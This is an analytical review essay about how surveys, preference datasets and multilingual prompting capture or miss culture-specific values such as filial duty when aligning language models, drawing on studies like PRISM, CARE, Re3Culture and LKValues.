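Suppose the 41 groups contain nothing about the Japanese duty *giri*, and two 50-year-old men in Osaka have the same education and give the same answers to every question. One has arranged his life around repaying people who helped him, and the other hardly thinks about it. The writing models receive identical information about them, so any difference between the two men's triplets is random.

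We can state this more generally. Let $u$ be how much a person cares about the missing value, $s$ their survey answers, $d$ their demographic details and $t$ the generated text. The models see only $s$ and $d$, so

$$I(u;t) \le I(u;s,d)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The text can't contain more information about *giri* than the survey answers and demographic details do, no matter how good the models are or how many triplets they write.

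The classifier's accuracy would not reveal the omission, because the classifier needs only enough differences to tell five countries apart. If a single question had a different answer in each country, accuracy could reach 100% with every other value missing. The GLOBE test covers nine dimensions, and a value outside them doesn't affect the score. The human evaluators knew their own cultures, but they had to choose one of two answers and could mention a missing value only in an optional comment box. One evaluator used the box to describe a value in their own terms, praising an answer for reflecting *ganbari*, the Japanese virtue of doing one's best.

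PLURAL's text does contain some concepts of this kind. In a sample, Agarwal and colleagues found *oyakoko*, the Japanese word for filial piety, and *meiwaku*, roughly the trouble one causes other people. This is encouraging evidence that models have these concepts and will use them in English when writing for someone in Japan. It is much weaker evidence about the respondent, who may have told an interviewer only that family was very important, leaving the model to add *oyakoko* as the reason.

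### The choice to write only in English

Agarwal and colleagues wrote every triplet in English so that only the values would vary, because models can be fluent in a language and still give advice that doesn't suit its speakers. Other evidence supports this choice. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers did not move closer to those of speakers of those languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested moral judgements in several languages, and models mostly agreed best with the human answers when working in English. They agreed better in English than in Chinese even on a set of questions that came from Chinese.

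One argument against using English is that translation can change the meaning of a survey answer. A respondent in Japan heard the questions in Japanese, but the writing model receives an English version and the number of the option she chose. If a Japanese word and its English translation imply different duties, as the Chinese *bu daode* and the English "immoral" do, the model interprets her answer using the English word. Using one language for everyone removes differences in wording, some of which may be differences in values.

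CARE also gives a reason to doubt that English is neutral. Guo and colleagues found that models answered questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture better in the local language than in English, although the gap was smaller for everyday common sense. This is compatible with *One Model, Many Morals*, since knowing a custom and judging a moral question are different tasks. But it suggests that a model writing in English for a Japanese respondent may leave out things it would have included in Japanese. Agarwal and colleagues could test this by generating the same triplets in both languages and asking Japanese readers to compare them.

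### PRISM's reach and its skew

PRISM avoids the survey's main limitation by letting people say what matters to them. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to describe their "values, core beliefs, guiding principles in life", and suggested thinking of what they would teach their children. Participants often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. They also wrote instructions for how an AI should behave.

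Participants then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to them, and two had to be about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they rated highest. Afterwards, they wrote feedback on the whole conversation, typically about 29 words.

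The accountant in Taipei could have put *xiào* in her profile, asked about it and complained if the answers missed the point, but the ratings might still have shown little about it. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of an AI sharing their values at 54 on average, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities such as being factual and well written. Yao and colleagues found that participants gave agreement with their values as a reason for preferring an answer in only 11.4% of the feedback from the conversations about values and controversies.

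PRISM's other weakness is its pool of participants. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and included large samples matched to the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. They tried to balance the rest of the world by region, but say the dataset still skews White, Western and educated and includes only English speakers. According to Agarwal and colleagues, over 65% of participants are White and more than 40% come from the United Kingdom or the United States. The dataset includes nine people from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. A developer could learn from nine people that somebody in India mentioned a value, but not how common that value is there.

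Kirk and colleagues used their own data to simulate letting different groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the average American was at least as satisfied with the choice as when the group was representative, but people who weren't white were worse off.

### CARE and the shortage of social norms

CARE covers fewer places but uses the local languages. Guo and colleagues began by searching existing collections for questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Much of what they found was generic, such as a question about how many hearts an octopus has. Of the 14,210 Arabic examples in Aya, a large collection written by native speakers, only 457 were about culture. Four English-language databases of cultural knowledge added just 50 to 61 questions per culture.

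Questions about social norms and everyday common sense were especially scarce. This is a problem for anyone studying values, because these categories cover what people expect of each other, such as what a son owes his mother, which a question about a famous temple won't reveal.

Native speakers studying abroad therefore wrote 646 new questions for CARE, looking for ideas in online posts about culture shock, which they found with searches such as "most surprised abroad". CARE has 16.6 times as many questions about norms and common sense as the six earlier sources combined. This method is a good way to find what people at home take for granted, but it favours differences that surprise a student in a foreign city. Those may not include duties that only become pressing when one's parents are old.

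The native speakers rated nine models' answers from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the culture. To train models, the team paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question. After DPO, Gemma 2 9B's score on social norms rose from 7.55 to 7.90 in Chinese, 6.33 to 6.93 in Arabic and 5.67 to 5.80 in Japanese. Mistral 7B, which started with much lower scores, hardly improved overall. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps most when a model already knows something about the culture. That fits the idea that preference training brings out existing concepts more easily than it creates new ones.

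CARE can teach a model a widely known norm, but it can't show how many people accept that norm. Its main ratings came from two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers. Nine others checked a sample and mostly agreed with them, which is reassuring for questions about customs, such as when to open a present. But two people can't show how much people across the Arab world disagree about whether a daughter may take a job abroad.

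### When a model sorts the answers

Re3Culture gives participants the most room to name their values. They choose the ones that matter from a list made for the question, add any that are missing, rank them and write their own answer. But a filter based on language models first removes questions that don't involve known dimensions, such as Schwartz's or Hofstede's. Participants might therefore never see a situation that raises only a value outside those dimensions.

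Even a value that someone adds may later be replaced with a standard label. To compare people's answers with a standard questionnaire, Yao and colleagues had a language model map the chosen values onto Schwartz's ten values. Developers analysing thousands of PRISM profiles or Community Alignment comments would probably do something similar.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and asked models which value each text expressed most clearly. Across the 20 models they analysed, the top answer was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, got 85.9% right.

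People also found the task hard. Two human annotators labelled each text independently and agreed on only 62.4% of the texts. On the 611 texts where both confirmed the official label, the models' accuracy was still just 70.6%, so ambiguous texts explain only a little of the error.

The errors mostly went in particular directions.

| Value in the text | Label the models gave instead | How often | The reverse error |
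|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and nature) | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you) | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation (novelty and excitement) | Hedonism (pleasure) | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity (restraint under social norms) | Security (safety and stability) | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition (respect for inherited customs) | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Stimulation and hedonism are easy to mix up. The other three rows are more worrying because models mistake one value for the other more often than the reverse, which biases the totals. Models recognised universalism in 47.5% of the texts that expressed it and benevolence in 81.8%. If a developer collected 100 texts of each kind, the models would label about 50 of them universalism and 111 benevolence. A community equally concerned with fairness to strangers and kindness to friends would seem to care more than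 twice as much about kindness.

Models also recognised only 60.5% of cases of tradition, although 90.7% of their tradition labels were correct. Across all ten values, they overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation (security, conformity and tradition) by 3.0. Relying on these labels would make a traditional community look slightly more liberal than it is.

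These figures may overstate how well the models identify values, because the test kept only texts that two other language models had labelled identically, about a third of the candidates that both had labelled. Ordinary comments are probably less clear. The figures may also understate the models' ability, because the prompt gave only the names of the values, and definitions might have helped. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since one labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

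The study covers only Russian, so it can't show whether the same values get lost in other languages. Researchers could find out using data from Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2024), who ran a competition on detecting Schwartz's 19 refined values in 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. The texts were in nine languages, including Greek, Hebrew and Turkish but no East Asian ones. Yet *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) used only the machine-translated English version of this collection.

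Models may well score better in English. In *One Model, Many Morals*, they did best in English on every part of ETHICS, a set of moral questions written in English. Their English scores were 0.93 out of 1 on commonsense morality and 0.92 on virtue, but only 0.77 on both justice and duty-based judgements. So accuracy varies by type of moral question as well as by language. Translating people's reasons into English before sorting them might raise the average score, but the translation could turn *xiào* into "respect".

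### One duty, three labels

Suppose 100 people in Taipei explain why they turned down a job abroad, and a model sorts their reasons into the ten values. Filial duty isn't one of the ten, so even a perfect classifier would have to put it under another value.

| Reason | People | Label |
|---|---|---|
| My parents raised me, and soon they will need my help | 24 | Benevolence |
| In our family, a grown child stays near her parents | 18 | Tradition |
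| Everyone would say I had abandoned them | 12 | Conformity |
| I was worried about the visa and my savings | 30 | Security |
| I like the freedom I have in my present job | 16 | Self-direction |

Every label is defensible. The first three reasons are all about *xiào*, which 54 people gave as their reason for staying. Although this is the most common reason in the city, it has no bar of its own on the developer's chart, which shows security at the top with 30, followed by benevolence with 24. A model trained on the chart might advise the next person to sort out the visa.

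Adding the three bars together would recover the 54 here only because nobody stayed for another kind of benevolence, such as looking after a sick friend. A developer would also have to know in advance that these three labels belonged together. Models would also mislabel some reasons. At the error rates Chetvergov and colleagues found, they would label only about 11 of the 18 tradition reasons as tradition, and two or three as conformity.

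Asking for the top three labels wouldn't help with a value that has no label, although it helped a lot in the Russian test. A "none of these" option might help. Chetvergov and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini that option when choosing their texts, and the model used it for 12% to 31% of the candidates, depending on the value another model had assigned. They didn't offer it to the models they tested or to the human annotators.

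## Does asking in people's own language bring out more of their values?

PRISM and PLURAL are both in English, and translation can turn *xiào* into "respect" before anyone answers a question. The natural remedy is to ask people in their own language.

Asking in people's own language could help in two ways. A model working in Chinese might ask better questions, or write candidate answers that mention filial duty. The accountant in Taipei might also express values in Chinese that she would leave out in English. Either effect could occur without the other, though people often merge them. Most of the evidence concerns models' own answers, and it is fairly discouraging.

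### Better Danish, but not always more Danish values

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also better match its speakers' values. They used nine models from Google's Gemma, AI2's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT-Turbo families. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and wrote the request in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese without naming a country.

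Another model then labelled each imaginary reply as for, against or neither. The score is the share of replies in favour, leaving out those labelled neither, so seven for, one against and two neither gives 7/8, or 0.875. A model's cultural fit is the rank correlation, across topics, between these scores and the share of real people in favour in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

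For model $j$ from family $f$, answering in language $l$, their regression predicts

$$\text{fit} = \alpha_j + \gamma_l\,c + \beta_{f,l}\,m$$

Here $m$ is the model's score on tests of that language, and $\alpha_j$ allows some models to fit better than others overall. $c$ measures how consistently the model answers when asked about the same topic again. Random noise lowers any correlation, so without $c$ a model could seem to acquire Danish values just by answering less erratically. If $\beta_{f,l}$ is positive, better language skill goes with closer fit after allowing for consistency.

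| Family | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OLMo | no clear effect | positive (0.44) | positive (0.29) | no clear effect |
| GPT-Turbo | negative (−0.24) | no clear effect | no clear effect | negative (−0.30) |

So language skill didn't reliably predict cultural fit. But with nine models in three families, each of these slopes is based on only about three models, and OpenAI changed much more than language skill between versions. I wouldn't read the negative slopes as evidence that learning Portuguese makes a model's values less Portuguese.

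The same study also offers some evidence that asking in people's own language helps. In English and Portuguese, all nine models fitted American values better than those of the other countries where people speak the language. In Danish only one did, and in Dutch none did. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text in a language spoken mainly in one country is more culturally uniform, which counteracts the American tilt. That's plausible, but results from two small, rich European countries can't establish it, so the researchers propose testing languages such as Japanese and Swahili.

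### Changing the language or naming the country

A developer who wants a model's answers to reflect Turkish values can write in Turkish, tell the model to answer as a Turkish person, or do both. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared these options in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), using ten models, 11 countries and 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's current questionnaire. Native speakers checked the translations. Prompts that gave no nationality asked the model to answer as "a human", because models otherwise sometimes replied that an AI doesn't need leisure time.

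The table shows how well differences between countries in the models' answers matched the real differences on four of Hofstede's six current dimensions. The figures are correlations averaged over the ten models.

| Dimension | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence versus restraint | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
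| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Achievement and success | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Naming the nationality helped more than changing the language. Across the whole study, doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English.

Asking in the local language made the models' answers to Hofstede's questions vary more between countries than naming the nationality in English did (an average of 21% of the mean, compared with 15%). Much of that variation had little to do with how the populations differ. But on whether homosexuality is justifiable, people's average answers varied about six times as much between countries as the models' answers did when only the language changed.

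Some of the mismatch may come from how the questions are worded. The official German version of a survey item about casual sex specifies frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version specifies sex outside marriage, while the English version specifies neither. Germans and Americans can give different answers partly because they are answering different questions, and a model that ignored the difference in wording would look badly aligned.

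Naming a nationality has its own drawback, which is stereotyping. Asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini wrote about leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". Whatever the prompt, the models' overall profiles stayed closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They measured how far a model's answer was from the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with a plain English prompt.

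| Model | Local language only | "The user is from…" | "Answer as a person from…" | "Predict how a person from… would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The distances started at 0.31 to 0.37, and even the best prompt removed only about a fifth of that distance. No prompt could have removed all of it, because the comparison was between one answer and a whole population's answers. If half of a country says yes and half says no, either answer is off by 0.5.

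The last column suggests that three of the four models contain more information about a country's values than appears in their answers when they are only asked to answer in its language. The omissions therefore seem to come from how the models answer by default rather than from a missing concept. But the gains were mostly on conspicuous topics such as religion and gender roles, and the models still had difficulty with a question about trust in institutions no matter how Wedgwood and colleagues phrased the request.

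Changing the prompt's language can move different models' answers in opposite directions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) kept the stated country the same and changed only the language of the prompt. Using the native language moved Claude's answers towards collectivist values and Gemini's towards individualist ones. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, studied JEV, a model that gives a probability for each survey option instead of writing text. Its answers for Saudi and American personas differed less in Arabic than in English.

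### Moral judgements in the survey's own languages

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), researchers at IMT Lucca and the University of Florence asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable 13 actions are, from dodging a bus fare to euthanasia. They used the wording and languages of each country's official questionnaires and asked every question ten times. Where a country's survey used several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each language.

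The answers varied considerably between languages, but they matched people's judgements best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model's answers also differed less between Western countries and the rest of the world than the survey answers did.

This convergence came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers stayed near typical Western levels in every language. On tax cheating, bribes and fare dodging, the model was stricter than people almost everywhere. On political violence, which people in most countries reject, its answers varied more between countries than people's did. A single score for "moral alignment" would not show these differences between topics.

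The study's method produces some of the overall convergence. About 86% of Kenya's questionnaires were in English, so Kenya's score consists mostly of the same answers as Britain's. The study also treats Mandarin as one language, which gives Taiwan and mainland China the same answers. These overlaps can't explain why Arabic answers about divorce resemble Western ones.

*One Model, Many Morals* compared models' decisions with people's moral values, which were recorded separately in each language, and found only sparse and inconsistent links between them. Changing the language of a question does change how models respond, but it doesn't reliably make them respond as speakers of that language would.

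### Models built for India

A model built for a particular country might do better in its language than a general-purpose one. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six models made for Indian users with six global ones. They first used ten survey questions to place the models on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions. When the questions were in English and named no country, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was.

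They then took 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. If $S$ is the similarity between two sets of answers, a model's tilt is

$$\frac{S(\text{model, India})-S(\text{model, US})}{1-S(\text{India, US})}$$

A tilt of +1 is fully Indian and −1 is fully American. Dividing by the difference between the countries keeps questions comparable, since a model has little room to lean either way when Indians and Americans nearly agree. For example, if a model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, and the countries' similarity to each other is 0.5, the tilt is (0.5 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2.

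Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, had a tilt of −0.22. It gave a 98% probability to the answer that military rule would be "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models only 0.06 towards India on average. On the two-dimensional map, asking in Hindi brought these models 18% closer to India, but mostly because it brought them closer to the United States, which lies in the same direction.

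These models default to American views, and they may also lack knowledge of Indian culture. Most of the Indian models were global models given further training, so Agarwal and colleagues could check what that training had added. Only one of the four they compared improved on multiple-choice questions about Indian culture, from 50% to 53%. Sarvam-M fell from 81% to 79%, and another model fell from 57% to 45%. The researchers blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially in pretraining. Still, Sarvam-M's 79% shows that a model can know a good deal about India and give American opinions.

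A developer's nationality doesn't seem to be enough either. Luther and Brown (2025) found in *The American Ghost in the Machine* that naming a culture moved seven of eight models closer to it. But the models had trouble with China, even though DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made two of them.

### The moral of the story

All of these studies use survey questions, so they can only detect values that the questions cover. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) instead uses an open task, which is to read a story and write its moral without being given a list of values. A reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper might conclude that hard work is rewarded, or that people who have plenty should share.

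The researchers took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, including Egypt, Japan, Brazil and Hungary. They used machine translation to get every summary in all 14 languages. For each of the 196 versions, three people who were fluent in the language and lived in a matching region each wrote a moral, for a total of 588 people. The researchers replaced about 12% of the morals because they looked AI-generated, and checked that including the removed morals would not change the main results.

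Seven models wrote morals for the same texts. The researchers compared morals by measuring the similarity of their embeddings, adjusting for length and for differences between stories.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals that were closer to a typical person's than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. Even a model that always wrote the most predictable moral would do well on this test, because an average is usually closer to each member of a group than the members are to one another.

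In the second comparison, all but two models gave morals for a story that varied less from language to language than people's did. Those two were small models whose morals also matched people's poorly, so their variety probably wasn't a sign of cultural sensitivity. For one story, the word for "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Writing the instructions in the local language as well made Gemini's morals more varied across languages, but GPT-4o's less varied.

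Wu and Piper interpret this as cultural flattening, but most of the missing variety may be between individuals rather than cultures. The morals people gave for a story had an average similarity of 0.42 across languages, and sharing a language raised it by only about 0.01. (The main text gives a p-value of 0.054 for this difference and an appendix gives 0.005.) So two Hungarians disagreed about a story almost as much as a Hungarian and a Brazilian did. A model that wrote one moral per language could not show disagreement within a language. Asking it many times in each language would show whether its morals vary more between languages than within one.

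The researchers also had two models label each moral with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it expressed. This table shows the share of morals that expressed none.

| Who wrote the morals | Labels by GPT-4o | Labels by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The two labelling models clearly applied different standards, so 35.9% is not a reliable estimate of the share of human morals that Schwartz's list misses. But both labelled people's morals as outside the list far more often than model-written ones. One Dutch reader's moral for the Korean novel was "Fate always finds you", which is hard to place under security, benevolence or any of the other eight values. The model-written morals leaned towards common values such as security and benevolence, and away from rarer ones such as power and hedonism.

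The instructions probably contributed to this. The prompt told each model to imagine being a native speaker from the country and to "reflect values that are important and widely accepted in your culture". People received no such instruction. A model that followed it would favour common values, so we can't tell how narrow its morals would have been without it.

Finally, readers in all 14 languages chose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. When people had written both morals, readers slightly preferred the one from their own language and region. When one was by a person and the other by GPT-4o, they usually preferred GPT-4o's, perhaps because it was more polished. A developer who built a preference dataset from these choices alone would conclude that the model's morals suited everyone, and would miss the wider range of morals that people wrote themselves.

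### Do people say different things in their own language?

The story study shows what people write in their own language, but each person wrote in only one language, so it can't show what they would have written in English. Community Alignment, in which Zhang and colleagues showed people answers in their local languages, has a similar limit. Participants in India used Hindi or English, but any difference between those two groups could come from the kinds of people who use each language rather than from the language itself.

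Some indirect evidence suggests that the right local word can help. Dranseika and colleagues' Chinese participants mentioned unfilial conduct more often when asked about *bu lunli* than about *bu daode*. But the English essays that Lewis and colleagues studied still carried associations from the writers' first languages, so the accountant might well bring up her parents in English too, though in less precise words.

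A model that helps people write could also change what they express. Agarwal and colleagues had 115 people in India write short pieces about subjects such as their favourite festival and food. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Suggestions from both models introduced Westernised or exoticised writing. Describing a festival is different from expressing values, but a model that helps someone phrase her reasons for staying in Taipei could plausibly alter them in the same way.

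To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign bilingual people in Taipei to discuss a job offer abroad in either Chinese or English. Half of each group would answer fixed questions written by people, and half would talk to a model. If filial duty came up more in Chinese even with the fixed questions, the language would be affecting the participants. If it came up more in Chinese only with the model, the model's behaviour would be the likelier cause.

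A simpler argument for using people's own languages, which holds however such an experiment turns out, is that many people can't take part in English at all. Community Alignment's English instructions excluded such people, and improving the questions would not recover their values.

### A language is not a culture

Most of these studies treat a language or a country as a stand-in for a culture. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons not to use language this way. First, languages and cultures don't match one to one, since English speakers don't all share the same values and one culture can use several languages. Second, models are worse at some languages than others, so a poor result in Hindi might reflect the model's weak command of the language.

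Countries are not much better as stand-ins for cultures. In Nigeria, the surveys that Vicario and colleagues used were 55% in English, 28% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 3% in Igbo, and a national average combines all of these speakers. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality to define cultures. Many of the papers described their own stand-in as too coarse. Researchers keep using countries because the large surveys publish their results by country, and a coarse measure may be good enough for a broad question, such as whether models lean American.

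Zhou and colleagues make a more serious objection to systems that collect statements such as "in this group, people believe X" from online text. Some Americans in the Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", and other Americans know this about Midwesterners and joke about it. Text about a culture mostly records what others know about the group, rather than how its members speak. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that a system trained on such text learns stereotypes, even when the stereotypes are accurate.

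Their objection applies less to surveys, which ask people about themselves, but applies directly to the prompts that worked best above, which asked a model to predict how a person from some country would answer. A model could do well at this by knowing what people generally believe about Taiwan, including that its people value filial duty. It would then predict the same answer for the accountant and her brother, who might have taken the job in Vancouver without hesitating.

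## How can missing values be found and added?

Researchers can avoid giving the accountant and her brother the same stereotyped answer by asking each of them what matters to them. But most ways of asking start from a list of values, and someone has to notice when one is missing. Researchers have tried asking chatbots for suggestions, letting participants add their own values, and having a model look for values in conversation.

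### Asking chatbots what the surveys missed

Sri Lanka has no official list of national values. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) set out to make a list for training and testing models. They first chose questions from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and Political Compass, an online political quiz. Because these might overlook local concepts, they also had seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, search the web for values associated with Sri Lankan society. They removed the suggestions that the survey questions already covered and wrote a scenario to test each of the remaining 15.

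The final survey covered 51 candidate values in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and 205 people answered it online. The team kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed. Respect for elders had the most support, with 97% endorsing it.

Including a value in a survey didn't guarantee that the survey would detect it. When Muthugala and colleagues asked directly about the importance of "political freedom", many people said it was not very important, but they endorsed it more strongly when a scenario described it. The researchers suspect that the term was unfamiliar. Political freedom still scored only 43% overall, and anti-corruption scored 8%. It's unlikely that nine in ten Sri Lankans don't mind corruption, and the researchers caution against treating these scores as direct measures of a value's importance.

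The majority rule also works against minorities. Since 162 of the 205 respondents were Sinhalese, a value that all the other respondents endorsed but no Sinhalese respondent did would have scored about 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their rule may exclude values that matter to fewer people. They don't seem to have applied it strictly, because the list they used to label news articles includes peace (32%) and cooperation (22%).

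That list also places local concepts under broader labels. *Attam*, a custom of exchanging labour, is a keyword under "cooperation", and the Buddhist concept of *metta*, or loving-kindness, is one under "compassion". The project recorded filial duty but split it between two labels, with filial piety under "family" and repaying one's parents under "gratitude".

The team then used the values to build training examples and a test in which models judge which of two statements is justifiable. Gemma 4 31B scored about 95% in both English and Sinhala without special training. A much smaller Qwen model improved from 49% to 80% in Sinhala after training on the examples, partly because it stopped giving answers in an invalid format. Aya Expanse 8B fell from 66% to 41%. The stronger models' high scores suggest they already had most of these values, which the researchers note are not unique to Sri Lanka.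 The test doesn't show whether those models would understand what neighbours owe each other under *attam*.

### Can a model reveal its own gaps?

If a value is missing because nobody asked about it, a chatbot can help, since it may have been trained on text about values that the survey missed. If a chatbot has a concept but doesn't use it by default, asking for it directly may be enough. But a model can't name a concept it lacks, so using seven chatbots helps only if at least one has concepts that the others don't. Web search can help them find more values, but a value that people discuss mostly in spoken Tamil would still be hard to find.

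Agreement between chatbots can make a list look more complete than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. If they catch $n_1$ animals the first time and $n_2$ the second, and $m$ animals are in both catches, the estimated population is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two chatbots each suggest 20 values, and 16 appear on both lists. The capture-recapture formula estimates that there are 25 values in total. The chatbots have named 24 between them, so only one seems to be missing. But the formula assumes that the two lists are independent and that every value could be listed. Chatbots trained on similar text will tend to miss the same values, and neither can find a value that nobody has written about.

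Chatbots are therefore an easy source of candidate values, but researchers still need a survey to check them. A survey that uses a fixed list of candidates can rule out bad suggestions but can't identify values the chatbots missed.

### Letting people add to the list

Participants in Re3Culture, the dataset from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, can add missing values to the lists they rank. Each participant first picks a topic and writes three to five rules about how people in their culture should behave. They then choose a situation, rank values and write an answer for it, once based on what their community expects and once on what they personally think. Yao and colleagues' reported averages imply that about 500 people completed this part, covering 6,402 situations.

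If someone extended the project to Taiwan, the accountant would have a good opportunity to mention *xiào*, because the topics include obedience to parents and family duties, and she would write her rules before seeing any list of values.

But language models strongly influenced what participants saw next. The situations came from chatbot logs and other datasets, and had to pass four filters. The first two kept questions that required a value judgement and came up in real life. For the third, models played people from the target culture and six others. A question passed only if the answers for the target culture differed enough from the rest in the values they expressed, and also in either the decision or the reasons for it. If the answers about the job in Vancouver were much the same for a simulated Taiwanese person as for a simulated American, the question could be dropped. This filter is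 therefore likely to remove the questions where models fail to capture a local value.

The fourth filter required a link to an established framework, but the value at stake did not need its own dimension in that framework. The Vancouver job example could pass because it sets tradition against self-direction, even though neither Schwartz's framework nor Hofstede's has a separate dimension for filial duty.

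Models also supplied the list of values by producing 544,447 statements of values, many while role-playing as people from 22 cultures. The researchers grouped English versions of these statements by their embeddings, which produced 396 values. A model gave each a short English name, and the names were translated for participants. One of the most common values, "avoiding burdening or inconveniencing others", is close to the Japanese concept of *meiwaku*. None of the 50 most common mentions parents. The closest is "fulfilling responsibility to care for dependents", which could equally describe raising a child.

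Participants saw only a short selection for each situation, with up to 12 values drawn from the list. Up to three places were reserved for values that models had named while playing the target culture. If there were too many candidates for the remaining places, each candidate $c$ received a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = 0.33\,r(c) - 0.67\,\max_{s}\,\text{sim}(c,s)$$

Here $r(c)$ measures how many cultures and models named the value $c$, on a scale up to 1. The second term is the similarity between $c$ and the closest value $s$ already selected.

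Suppose "caring for family" is already on the list. "Repaying one's parents" has $r = 0.2$ and a similarity of 0.6, while "respecting people's choices" has $r = 0.9$ and a similarity of 0.5. Their scores are −0.34 and −0.04, so "respecting people's choices" is added. A local value that resembles a widely shared one does worse on both terms. The three reserved places are its main protection, but they only help if models know about the value.

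Participants could still add the value themselves, but Yao and colleagues don't report how often participants did so or which values they added. For the analysis, the researchers matched any value that wasn't on the list to the nearest of the 396, so *xiào* would count as whichever English phrase had the most similar embedding. Using a shared list was sensible, because otherwise "looking after Mum and Dad" and "duty to one's parents" would count as different values. But the researchers could report people's original wording alongside the standard label.

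Counting the values that participants add would probably underestimate how many were missing, because adding a value takes more effort than selecting one. Researchers could measure the size of this underestimate by leaving a known value off the list for half of the participants. If 54% of those shown filial duty select it, and only 9% of the others add it, the option to add values catches one case in six.

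The quality checks may also have affected the results. Reviewers sent back descriptions of community values that represented "only a very small minority viewpoint", though they accepted unusual views held by an identifiable group. They also flagged participants whose personal and community answers were too similar, and anyone with more than 80% similar answers failed the check. This probably caught some people who copied their answers, but someone who fully shared her community's view of *xiào* could have failed too.

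### What ranked values reveal

This effort is worthwhile only if it reveals something a questionnaire would miss. The participants had also completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's general scores could predict which of two values she would put first in a particular situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

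Priorities depend on the subject. On average, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices.

The 53% may understate how useful questionnaires are. A model had to sort each ranked value into one of Schwartz's ten types, and mistakes would tend to push the result towards 50%. The test also compared only values the person had already chosen as relevant, and a questionnaire might be better at predicting which values she would consider at all. Still, her general scores would be a poor basis for advice about a particular job offer.

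People's choices between chatbot answers aren't a reliable guide to their values either. In PRISM feedback from 775 conversations, only 11.4% gave value agreement as a reason, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. If values often decided the choice, we would expect people to mention them more when the two answers differed more in values. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs into four equal groups, from the most similar values to the least. The shares mentioning value agreement were 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%, with no steady increase. But people don't always say when values affect their choices. For example, the accountant might call an answer "helpful" because it took her parents seriously.

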